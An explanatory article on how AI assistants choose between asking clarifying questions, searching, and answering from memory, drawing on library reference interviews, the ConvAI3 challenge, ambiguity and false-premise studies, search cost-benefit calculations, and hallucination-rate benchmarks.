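# When an AI assistant should ask the user, search, or answer directly

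## The three choices and what each one costs

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. For almost any request, it can answer from what the model learned in training, look something up, or ask the user a question. A poor choice leaves the user with a wrong answer, a needless wait, or a question whose answer was already obvious.

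The answer to "When is my tax return due?" depends on the country and on whether the user is filing for themselves or for a business. Individuals in the United States normally file by April 15, American partnerships by mid-March, and people in Britain who file online by January 31. Perhaps only the user knows which of these applies. The date can also change. In 2020, the United States moved its April deadline to July 15 because of the pandemic, so even if the user names the country, the assistant may need to search for this year's date. If the user only wants to know what a tax return is, the assistant can answer directly, because any current model can explain that from memory.

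Two further responses lie between answering and asking. The assistant can answer on a stated assumption, or it can abstain.

| Response | What the assistant does | With the tax question |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Replies from the model's training and the conversation so far, with no lookup | Gives April 15, the usual American date |
| Search | Looks outside the model: on the web, in the user's files and records, or in stored past conversations | Opens the tax authority's page for this year |
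| Clarifying question | Asks the user what they want, or for a detail the task needs | Asks which country the user files in |
| Stated assumption | Answers, and names the reading it adopted so that the user can correct it | Gives April 15 "if you file as an individual in the United States" |
| Abstaining | Admits that it does not know instead of guessing | Replies that it cannot confirm this year's date |

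An assistant can combine the three choices. It might ask for the country, search for the date, and then answer assuming the user files as an individual.

### Librarians and a calendar program

Librarians faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. They use a conversation called the reference interview to work out what a visitor needs. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces it to an 1876 paper by Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Massachusetts. The classic analysis is Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), which drew on long taped interviews with specialist librarians. People "seldom ask at first for what they want", he wrote. A need starts as a vague dissatisfaction, becomes a rambling description in the head, then a clear statement, and finally a question trimmed to fit what the visitor thinks the library's files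 can deliver. The librarian hears the trimmed question and works backwards. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to be about a company proposal on commercial aviation. Sometimes the librarian paused for a brief search and came back with "Is this what you mean?" Taylor had no quantitative data, and he chose specialist librarians partly because their visitors brought substantive questions, so his rule may not apply to small ones, such as a request for a filing date, which may well be meant literally. Librarians still conduct reference interviews, and the *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2023* (2023) are written for staff who do. Goldin's complaint that chatbots skip this step is too sweeping, since some assistants now have a dedicated tool for asking.

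*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), an early and clear treatment of these choices in software, describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that worked alongside the Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment or a look at the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in the appointment, whichever had the highest expected benefit for the user. A question usually annoys someone who wants no appointment less than an unwanted calendar does, but if they do want one, asking is usually worse than just creating it. The rule is therefore to do nothing when the probability is low, ask in the middle range, and act when it is high. The boundaries between these ranges depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar does more harm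 when the user is deep in other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts.

Horvitz also planned for users who ignored LookOut's questions. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it could not determine a day and hour, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user, which is similar to stating an assumption. Nobody had asked LookOut for anything, so it could always stay silent, whereas a present-day assistant that has just received a direct request should give some reply. Horvitz presented reasoning, a working prototype and some timing data from users, but reported no test of whether LookOut's choices left people better off.

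### How a model answers, searches and asks

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until the model continues a passage much as its training text would. This also encodes many facts in the weights. To answer from memory, the model reads the conversation and uses the weights to produce a reply piece by piece. It doesn't consult any documents, so the reply has no source or date. The weights also contain nothing about events after the training text ends, which developers call the knowledge cutoff, so the model can state an outdated deadline as fluently as a current one.

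A model searches the web through other software. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool it may use. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured instruction instead of ordinary prose. The software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, this cycle can repeat many times before the final reply, which cites its sources. The documentation's example is a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model sends the query "claude shannon birth date", gets back a page title, a web address and the date the page was last updated, and replies with the birth date and a link to Wikipedia. The example is odd, because by Anthropic's own criteria established facts need no search.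 The model decides whether to search, but a developer can encourage or discourage searching through standing instructions and can limit the number of searches.

The simplest way to ask is to end a reply with a question, but this turned out to be clumsy in the middle of a long task. *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it built its coding assistant Claude Code, reports that plain-text questions seemed to take users longer than necessary to answer. The team first attached questions to the tool through which the model submits a plan. This confused the model, which had to deliver a plan and open questions about it at the same time. Next the team had the model write its questions in a fixed format, but the model added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. The team then succeeded with a separate tool for asking questions. When the model calls it, the application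 displays the questions and the work stops until the user replies.

According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, each call to that tool can carry one to four questions, with two to four options each. Four options cannot cover the world's countries, so for the tax question the application would have to add a box where the user can type. Requests for permission, such as to delete a file, go through the same channel but serve a different purpose from clarifying questions, which ask what the user wants or for a detail that the task needs.

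### What can be missing from a request

"When is my tax return due?" can go wrong in three separate ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The request may be ambiguous, meaning it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. Many people say "tax return" when they mean the refund. A user who means the refund wants to know when the money will arrive, so an accurate filing deadline doesn't help. Searching the web won't show which one this user meant, but the conversation might, if the user has just mentioned waiting for a payment.

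The request may also be underspecified, meaning that it has one reading but leaves out a detail the assistant needs. For example, the user may clearly be asking about the tax filing deadline but not say for which country. The assistant could ask the user, or it might find the country on last year's return in a folder it can open.

Searching is the natural choice when the model lacks a fact about the world or has an outdated version of it, such as this year's date for a recurring event. Asking the user would make no sense, because that fact is what they want to know.

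A request can have all of these gaps at once. Its clarification need, the extent to which it requires a question before anyone can answer it well, comes in degrees, and the ConvAI3 research challenge of 2020 scored it from 1 to 4. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), a study of when assistants should interrupt their users, lists three places where the missing information might be: the conversation so far, somewhere that tools can reach, or the user's head alone. By its criteria, it can be worth asking a shopper for a size preference they haven't mentioned, but a question about a price that is on the product page is avoidable.

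### What each choice costs

A wrong answer reads like a right one, so the user has no reason to check it. The harm depends on the direction of the error. A British user who is told that the tax filing deadline is April 15 will file more than ten weeks late and owe a penalty, while an American who is told January 31 will only hurry. So the chance of error alone is a poor guide to whether an assistant should answer from memory. Being right nine times in ten may be good enough for a trivia question but not for a deadline.

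**A search takes time and money.** The user waits while the search runs. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches and estimates that a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison ten or more. Developers also pay for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model reads. In the Shannon example, a one-line question came to 6,039 tokens of input. Search results stay in the conversation, so the developer pays for them again at each later turn. For a single tax question, this costs pennies, but it becomes a real expense for a company that handles millions of requests, most of which the model could have answered without searching.

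Searches can also return bad pages. A search for a tax deadline can easily turn up last year's article or advice for another country, and a model that relies on such a page has spent time searching only to give a wrong answer with a citation. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting searches to sites they trust, such as the tax authority's.

Searching also reduces the user's privacy, because the query goes to a search service. "UK self assessment deadline" reveals little, but if a model adds the user's employer, income and recent divorce to get a more precise result, it shares those details with a third party, and the user may never see the query. Anthropic's tool also lets developers attach the user's approximate location, down to the city. That could save the assistant from asking which country the user is in, but it shares another personal detail and would mislead the assistant if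 the user is travelling.

**A question takes the user's attention.** The user has to stop, read it, perhaps find a document, type a reply, and wait longer for the answer they came for. Together these make up the interruption cost, which the number of questions measures only roughly. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two customer-service agents each ask one question about the same request. One wastes the customer's time by asking them to confirm the only order they have, while the other proposes a replacement item, which only the customer can approve.

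To capture the difference, Zhang and colleagues count one unit of effort for every question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A language model rates the last two. The researchers had people compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Setting ties aside, people agreed with the measure about which conversation took more effort 75% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. With that level of agreement, a score of this kind is more informative about averages than about any single question.

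**A question may also go unanswered.** The user may close the window or go to lunch, and Claude's tool for asking can wait indefinitely while the task is stalled. Some sessions have no user present. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar tool, which the server removes from unattended sessions. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a fix OpenAI made to keep its model from sending questions that would never be displayed.

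The in-between responses have smaller drawbacks. Stating an assumption makes the reply longer and relies on the user to notice when the assumption is wrong, which a hurried reader may not do. Abstaining misleads nobody, but the user then has to find the date alone.

Whether a search or a question is worth the time and effort depends on the value of information, which is how much learning something before acting is expected to improve the outcome. If every answer the user could give would lead to the same reply, the question isn't worth asking, however quick it is. Tax deadlines can differ by months between countries, so it is well worth asking which country the user is in, unless they have already said that they live and work in Leeds.

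## Telling whether a request is unclear

An assistant must notice that a request is unclear before it can judge whether a question is worth asking. The ConvAI3 challenge, also called ClariQ (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), made this step a task that researchers could score. Competing teams had to work out when to ask a clarifying question and which question to ask. A search engine can cover an ambiguous request by mixing results for several readings on one page. The challenge focused on conversational assistants, which usually give one answer and so must either pick a reading or ask.

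### The ConvAI3 challenge

The ConvAI3 competition was based on Qulac, a dataset of clarifying questions that Mohammad Aliannejadi, one of the organisers, had released with other colleagues the year before. Qulac took its topics from TREC, an American programme for testing search engines. The organisers added topics from later TREC rounds, bringing the total to 298, and had experts rewrite the keywords as requests someone might make to an assistant.

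The organisers use the term "facets" for the different things a user might want from a topic. Someone who asks about Neil Young may want to buy his albums, read about his life, find lyrics or sheet music, or see his tour dates. The dataset lists 1,070 facets for 298 topics, and all but 48 of the topics have more than one.

For *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021), two annotators scored how much each request needed clarification, from 1 (no need to ask) to 4 (no answer possible without asking). A third annotator settled disagreements. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "What is average charitable donation?" scored 1, and "How to prepare for the GMAT?" (a business school entrance test) scored 2. "I'm looking for information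 on worm" scored 4, since the user could mean an earthworm, a parasite or a kind of computer virus.

"What is von Willebrand Disease?" scored 3, which looks odd today because any current model would explain that it is an inherited bleeding disorder and let the user ask for more. The score makes more sense for a system that can return only one search result and has to choose among pages on symptoms, treatment and inheritance. So even careful annotators' scores depended partly on the kind of system they had in mind.

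Predicting the scores was hard. The best classifier, a version of RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's, reached an F1 of 0.61 on the test requests. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the classifier is right when it gives a particular score with how many of the requests with that score it finds. The published figures imply that it matched the annotators exactly on 40 of the 61 test requests, missed by one point on 17 and missed by two points on four. Even a one-point error can change whether an assistant asks or answers. The test was also small enough for chance to affect the results. The entry with the best F1 on the validation requests, 0.70, fell to 0.48 on the test.

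### What a bad question does

To test the choice of question, the organisers needed a set of questions and replies. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played the assistant. They looked for facets in three pages of search results and wrote six questions for each request. Two experts then removed duplicates and filled gaps, and the final set had 3,304 questions. Other workers played the user. Each received a request and a facet, and answered a question as if that facet were what they really wanted. For example, one request was "What is Fickle Creek Farm?" When the assistant asked whether the user wanted the farm's location, the worker replied that no, they wanted to know where to buy its products.

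Each competing system picked a question from the stock or asked none. The scoring program added the question and the user's reply to the original request, searched with the combined text, and checked whether the results were more relevant. The main measure, NDCG@3, rates the first three results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant pages near the top.

| What the system asked | NDCG@3 on the test requests |
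|---|---|
| The ideal question, picked with hindsight | 0.211 |
| The question chosen by the best trained model | 0.127 |
| Nothing | 0.113 |
| The worst question | 0.010 |

Asking the ideal question nearly doubled the quality of the results, while asking the worst one cut it by more than 90%. A system that asked the ideal question half the time and the worst one the other half would average 0.110, slightly below a system that never asked. The best trained model achieved only about 13% of the gain from the ideal question.

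ClariQ (2020), the organisers' page for the competition, ranks 28 entries on the test requests. The entry that never asked a question came seventh, and it beat all the others on a measure of how high up the first relevant page appeared. On the validation requests, however, every other entry had beaten it on NDCG@3. The teams had learned which questions suited familiar topics, but most of that skill did not carry over to new ones. Neither measure accounts for the time users spend answering questions, so the case for not asking was stronger than the rankings suggest.

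The scoring method probably exaggerates the damage a bad question would do today. It added the question's words to the search even when the user had answered no, so a question about the farm's location could bring up maps for someone who wanted to buy vegetables. A current model can understand the "no" and drop the subject, so the main harm is wasted time. Models have also become better at asking useful questions. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions written by language models improved search results more than those written by people.

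Four teams went on to a second stage with live users in the autumn of 2020. At each turn, their systems had to decide whether to answer or ask a question, and then interpret the user's reply. The organisers wanted users to judge whether the questions were natural as well as relevant. In their example, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the assistant asks whether they want the opening hours, then whether they want to know how many elephants there are. The second guess is correct, but it is tiresome to be taken through a list of guesses.

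The published comparison covers the winning system, from the team NTES_ALONG, and the runner-up, TAL ML. Judges compared 120 pairs of conversations and preferred the winner's clarifying questions 56% of the time, a margin that chance could explain. After several turns, the two systems' search results scored 0.055 and 0.052 on NDCG@3, less than half the first-stage score with no question asked, although the two stages used different conversations. The comparison of conversations did not include a system that never asked questions, so it could not show whether the questions helped live users.

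### The same request can need a question from one model and not another

ConvAI3 gave each request one score, regardless of which system would receive it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that this is a mistake, because a model can act only on the interpretations of a request that it can answer.

Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" In the 1967 film it was Sterling Holloway, and in the 2016 film it was Scarlett Johansson. They call the number of correct answers that a question allows its world ambiguity, which is two here. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can supply. If W is the set of all correct answers and M is the part of W that the model knows, the size of M decides the response:

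- If M is empty, the model should abstain.
- If M contains one answer, the model should give it.
- If M contains two or more, the model should ask the user which reading they meant.

Suppose model A knows the cast of both films, while model B, which is smaller, knows only the 2016 cast. Model A has two different answers and no way to choose between them, so it should ask which film the user means. Model B should reply "Scarlett Johansson", because if it asked which film and the user said 1967, it couldn't answer. The request's wording and world ambiguity are the same in both cases.

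To count the answers a model knows, Tang and colleagues express each reading of the user's question as a clarification, which here means a more specific version of that question, not a question put to the user. A clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. If the user asked who voiced the snake, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" qualifies, but "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" does not, because its answer doesn't answer the user's question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same reading, even if their wording differs.

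Under these conditions, each group of equivalent clarifications corresponds to exactly one correct answer. If someone can phrase a clarification for every correct answer, the number of readings equals the number of correct answers, so a program can count answers instead of comparing meanings. Counting answers also merges readings that lead to the same reply, which are not worth asking the user about.

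In their method, CircleClar, the model lists all plausible answers six times, and the program merges duplicates. For each candidate, the model writes a clarification that should lead to it, then answers the clarified question ten times without seeing the candidate. The program keeps the candidate if it appears in at least six of the ten answers. If model B had also invented a name for the 1967 film, it would probably give different names across the ten answers, and the program would discard the invented one. The check cannot catch a false answer that the model repeats every time. The method is also slow, taking 28 model calls for two candidates before the user sees anything, plus further calls to merge answers with the same meaning.

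The researchers tested four models: two sizes of Qwen3, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Most of the test questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and clear questions that people had typed into Google. They used 1,000 of its ambiguous questions and a corrected set of 100, as well as 96 database requests. To test what a model knew, they asked it the dataset's clarified questions and counted an answer as known if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten (eight for the database requests).

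CircleClar recovered the set of known answers better than the other methods in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the corrected set, it found exactly the right answers for 54% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 28% when the model listed plausible answers once. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar and the single list both got 35% exactly right, perhaps because large models already produce a good enough list in one attempt. An older method called ICE got 50% with GPT-5.5, helped by a cutoff that the researchers had tuned for each model and dataset.

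Existing methods for detecting ambiguous requests were mostly little better than chance at detecting whether a given model had two or more answers, even though earlier work had found them good at detecting ambiguity in the question itself. This supports the distinction between world and model ambiguity. It also helps explain why a count from CircleClar generally helped models choose better between answering, asking and abstaining, while stating the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement over general advice to ask when necessary.

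However, Tang and colleagues scored those choices against their own rule, without involving users, who probably wouldn't always be happy with it. If the user had the 1967 film in mind, model B's answer, "Scarlett Johansson", is wrong. Answering "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would take only a few more words and let the user spot the mistake. Model B might also know that an older film exists without knowing who was in it. The researchers acknowledge that their count ignores readings that a model recognises but cannot answer. An assistant with a search tool could look up the older cast, and would then face the same choice as model A. For such an assistant, M should include what it can find as well as what it remembers.

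The rule can also make an assistant ask too often. One question in the corrected set is "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" Botanists call it a fruit, while cooks call it a vegetable. Under the rule, a model that has learned both senses should ask which one the user means, even though one sentence could cover both. Larger models have learned more of the alternative answers, so the rule would make them ask more often, but they can also better cover those answers in a short reply.

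A clarification-need score based only on the request is a useful warning that people could read the request in different ways. Whether a particular assistant should ask a particular user also depends on what the assistant can answer and how easily one reply could cover every reading.

### Models that notice ambiguity still rarely ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how language models respond when asked to answer a question with what they say when asked whether it is ambiguous. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family on each task separately, with and without Wikipedia passages on the subject. The 1,000 questions came from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Another language model then checked each answer for a refusal or a clarifying question.

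Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions by what is unclear. The unclear part may be the time ("Who was the president?") or the place ("When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain). Several people may share a name, as with "Who is Ben Stone?", or a work may exist in several versions, as with "Who played Annie?" A phrase can also have two meanings. The scope is unclear in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battlefield. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names more often than people did and scope much less often. Even an assistant that is good at spotting shared names may therefore miss that the user wants a different level of detail.

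The table shows results for six of the ten models, without the Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
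| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Models that can recognize ambiguous questions still rarely ask about them. GPT-4.1 judged three-quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked about only two. No model asked about more than 5% of them, and refusals were even rarer overall. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers over expressions of doubt.

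The paper's title overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity, though. Most of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds. If accuracy on ambiguous questions and accuracy on clear ones count equally, the best of the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averages 62%, where guessing would give 50%. If GPT-4o had asked every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked needlessly on 62% of the clear questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than most models, but no more often when the question was ambiguous than when it was clear. Instructing these models to ask more would not fix this, because they were mostly poor at judging when to ask.

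Some of the apparent errors may come from the dataset. Tang and colleagues found AmbigQA questions that were wrongly labelled "ambiguous", such as "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which annotators had written separate versions for 2014, 2016 and 2017. Su and Cardie's prompt may also have led models to call too many questions ambiguous, since its definition included any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts".

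The Wikipedia passages raised models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they also made models even less likely to ask for clarification. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, while GPT-4o stopped asking altogether. When models judged whether questions were ambiguous, the passages led six of the ten to flag fewer of the ambiguous ones and four to flag more. Su and Cardie think that models treat a relevant passage mainly as a sign that the question has an answer. An assistant that searches before considering whether a request is clear therefore risks missing the ambiguity. For example, a page about the 2016 *Jungle Book* names one actor for the snake and may not suggest that the user had another film in mind.

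Assistants probably ask more often in normal use than these low rates suggest, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer. They also counted a reply as a plain answer if it covered both readings or named the one it had adopted. "Sterling Holloway in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016" would therefore count as a failure to show awareness, although it serves the user well. The models are old by late 2026, and an appendix lists Claude 4.5 models where the main text has Claude 3.5, so it isn't certain which versions produced the Claude figures. The study is good evidence that a model's ability to discuss ambiguity is a poor guide to whether it will ask, but its percentages are not reliable estimates for current assistants.

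People often fail to ask too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a building task where one player gives instructions and another carries them out. A human builder told to do "the same thing" started work without asking what that meant, then discovered that much of the work had to be mirrored. A model given an equally vague reference, "the previous one", offered the two possible meanings and asked which was right. Asking first isn't always better in such a task, since a builder who guesses wrong can remove a few blocks.

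### Requests built on a false premise

Some requests are clear and complete but assume something untrue. An example is "Why did the United States move its April 2019 tax deadline to July?", since the move happened in 2020. A clarifying question would only delay the correction the user needs, and answering the question as asked would mean making up a reason for something that never happened.

Models that can detect missing information may still accept false information in its place. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model is asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gives no prices. When the prompt adds the irrelevant detail that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that it cannot determine the total. When the prompt adds an invented price of $3 each, the model uses it to calculate an answer of $42. This is arguably fair, because the prompt's wording,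 "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", can be read as a supposition. In another test, models attributed an invented figure to the passage they were reading, which is harder to excuse.

Models differ widely in how often they go along with a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, tested it on 110 questions with false premises. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable model. It also refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions that it could have answered.

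Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that telling a model to check a question's premise can backfire. Wagner had five small models judge whether the premises were sound in real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Wagner measured the models' judgement with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen false-premise question as more doubtful than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached only 0.67. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes the question, reached 0.69 to 0.78, so the models carried some information about false premises that was missing from their replies.

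With an ordinary prompt, one of the models Wagner tested, Llama-3.1-8B, never explicitly challenged a false premise in 120 attempts. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it insisted that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. If one question in four has a false premise, about 70% of its objections would be unfounded. Wagner then used the internal classifier to decide which questions should get the extra instruction. The model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones, so about half of its objections would be justified at the same rate of false premises. That is still too many false alarms for everyday use, but larger models may judge premises better, and Wagner tested none above 14 billion parameters.

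## When the request is clear: answer from memory or search

An American who asks "When is my individual tax return due this year?" has made a clear request, so a clarifying question would waste their time. The assistant can answer April 15 from memory or search to check whether that date holds this year.

### Signs that favour each choice

An assistant has the strongest reason to search when the fact changes over time, as prices, office holders and software versions do. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes the question "Where was the last world cup held?", with Qatar as the correct answer. That answer became outdated within months, when North America hosted the 2026 tournament. A model's weights don't mark facts as expired, so the model has to infer from the kind of question, and from today's date if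 the application supplies it, that the answer may have changed.

An assistant also has more reason to search when a fact is obscure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) tested models on about 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by visits to each subject's Wikipedia page. The models of the time did well on popular subjects and badly on rare ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Models have since learned many more obscure facts, but there are still some they don't know. Obscurity is a separate problem from change, since an obscure fact, such as who won a village election in 1974, can be fixed. A system that searches only for rare subjects may confidently name a country's previous leader, because the current leader is famous but can change overnight.

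Other signs that the assistant should search come from the user's situation. Someone disputing a bill needs a page they can point to, which an answer from memory doesn't provide. Someone asking about a drug dose could be harmed by an error, so checking the answer matters more than it would for a pub quiz question. The last sign is uncertainty in the model's answer, if the system can detect it.

An assistant should answer directly when the fact is stable and widely documented, such as what a tax return is. It should also do so when the request contains everything needed, such as translating a paragraph, or when the user would immediately spot an error. When these signs conflict, the assistant has to weigh them against each other. For example, the usual dose of a common painkiller is stable and well documented, but an error could be serious.

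### When a search pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the model's memory is right. If memory is wrong, a search corrects it with probability *c*. If memory is right, a search misleads the model with probability *m*, for instance by turning up last year's page. After a search, the chance of a right answer is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)c.

Let *V* be the harm done by a wrong answer and *k* the cost of the search, in the same units. Searching pays when the expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost:

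V[(1 − p)c − pm] > k, or equivalently p < (c − k/V) / (c + m).

Suppose a search corrects 80% of wrong answers, spoils 5% of right ones, and costs 5 cents, including the fee, the tokens and the user's wait. If a wrong answer does $1 of harm, the model should search when it is less than (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 88%, sure of its answer. For example, a model that is 70% sure should search, because answering from memory carries an expected harm of 30 cents, while searching cuts the chance of error to 9.5%, for a total expected cost of 14.5 cents. At 95%, it should answer from memory, at an expected cost of 5 cents instead of nearly 11 for searching.

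| Harm of a wrong answer | Search if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | 35% |
| $1 | 88% |
| $10 | 93.5% |
| $100 | 94.1% |

The threshold barely rises after the second row. Above about 94% confidence, this search is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one, so it isn't worth doing however serious an error would be. A better source helps with high-stakes facts. If the assistant searches only the tax authority's site and *m* falls to 1%, the 94% limit rises to almost 99%.

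Real searches can be much worse than the one in this example. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3, a leading model of the time, a Wikipedia passage for every question. From memory, it had answered 34% of the questions correctly. The passage turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of all questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. That makes *c* about 26% and *m* about 29%, so even if searching took no time or money, it would have helped only when confidence was below 47%. In most of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the passage did not contain the answer.

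The calculation treats *c* as the same for every question, which overstates the benefit of searching. The facts a model is least sure of are often those the web covers worst, so a search may help least on those questions.

### Four ways to make the decision

Some systems use the wording of the request to decide whether to search. A rule might trigger a search whenever the request contains "today" or "latest". Mallen and colleagues used a popularity rule, looking up a subject only if its Wikipedia page had fewer visits than a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. A query classifier replaces the rule with a small model trained on examples. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Adaptive-RAG, as routing requests by their estimated complexity. Both methods take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they go wrong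 when the wording gives no clue. For example, the answer to "Who runs the Bank of England?" can change, but the question doesn't mention time. Rules and classifiers also don't measure what the current model knows, so a classifier fitted to one model's mistakes becomes outdated when the developer installs a better model.

Another approach is to search when the model's confidence is low. The system can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, but the model may output 95% for a fact it made up. The system can instead use the probability the model assigned to each token. FLARE, an earlier method, has the model draft its next sentence. If the draft contains low-probability tokens, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. However, a low probability can reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the fact. For example, even when the model has the right date, it may split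 its probability between "April 15" and "15 April".

A system can also read confidence from the model's internal activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of these activations whether the model needs a tool. The probe picked up a strong signal even in models that failed completely when they had to reason about the choice in words before acting. Using it cut unnecessary tool calls while keeping accuracy on hard tasks. Wagner similarly found that activations carried information about false premises that was missing from the replies. But companies that sell closed models rarely give outside developers access to the activations, and each new model needs its own probe.

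A system can also check whether repeated answers agree, which needs no such access. It asks the model the same question, say, ten times and searches unless most of the answers match. CircleClar used the same check to discard invented answers. In both uses, a misconception that the model repeats every time will pass. If the model reasons at length, ten answers may also use more resources than the search they were meant to avoid.

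All these confidence measures show how strongly the training data supports an answer, so an outdated answer can still score high if it was well supported when the data was collected. A system that relies on confidence therefore still needs a separate check for facts that change.

The fourth approach trains the model to make the choice itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that score well. The developer can give one point for a right answer and subtract a small penalty for each search. The model then learns to search when doing so raises its chance of being right by more than the penalty, without having to calculate *p*, *c* or *m*.

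The results depend on the scoring and on the searches used for practice. Xie and colleagues point out that training often rewards only the final outcome, with no penalty for searching, so the model benefits from an extra search even if it helps only one time in a thousand. If the penalty is too high, the model learns to guess. And if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, the model can only gain points by guessing. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* criticises an earlier study for practising with tools that returned the correct answer. A model trained with such tools would have no reason to learn that pages can be misleading.

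### How often models guess

The best current measurements of guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, where the testing firm Artificial Analysis describes its methods, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without tools. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that says "I don't know" to every question it can't answer to 100% for one that always guesses.

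| Model | Tested | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

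The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a high rate does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave a wrong answer to about 5% of the whole test. The test's overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Opus 5.5's answers were right about four times in five, compared with more than nine times in ten for Carbon. Many users would prefer Opus 5.5 for trivia, but Carbon is the better choice for a filing deadline, unless the assistant can search.

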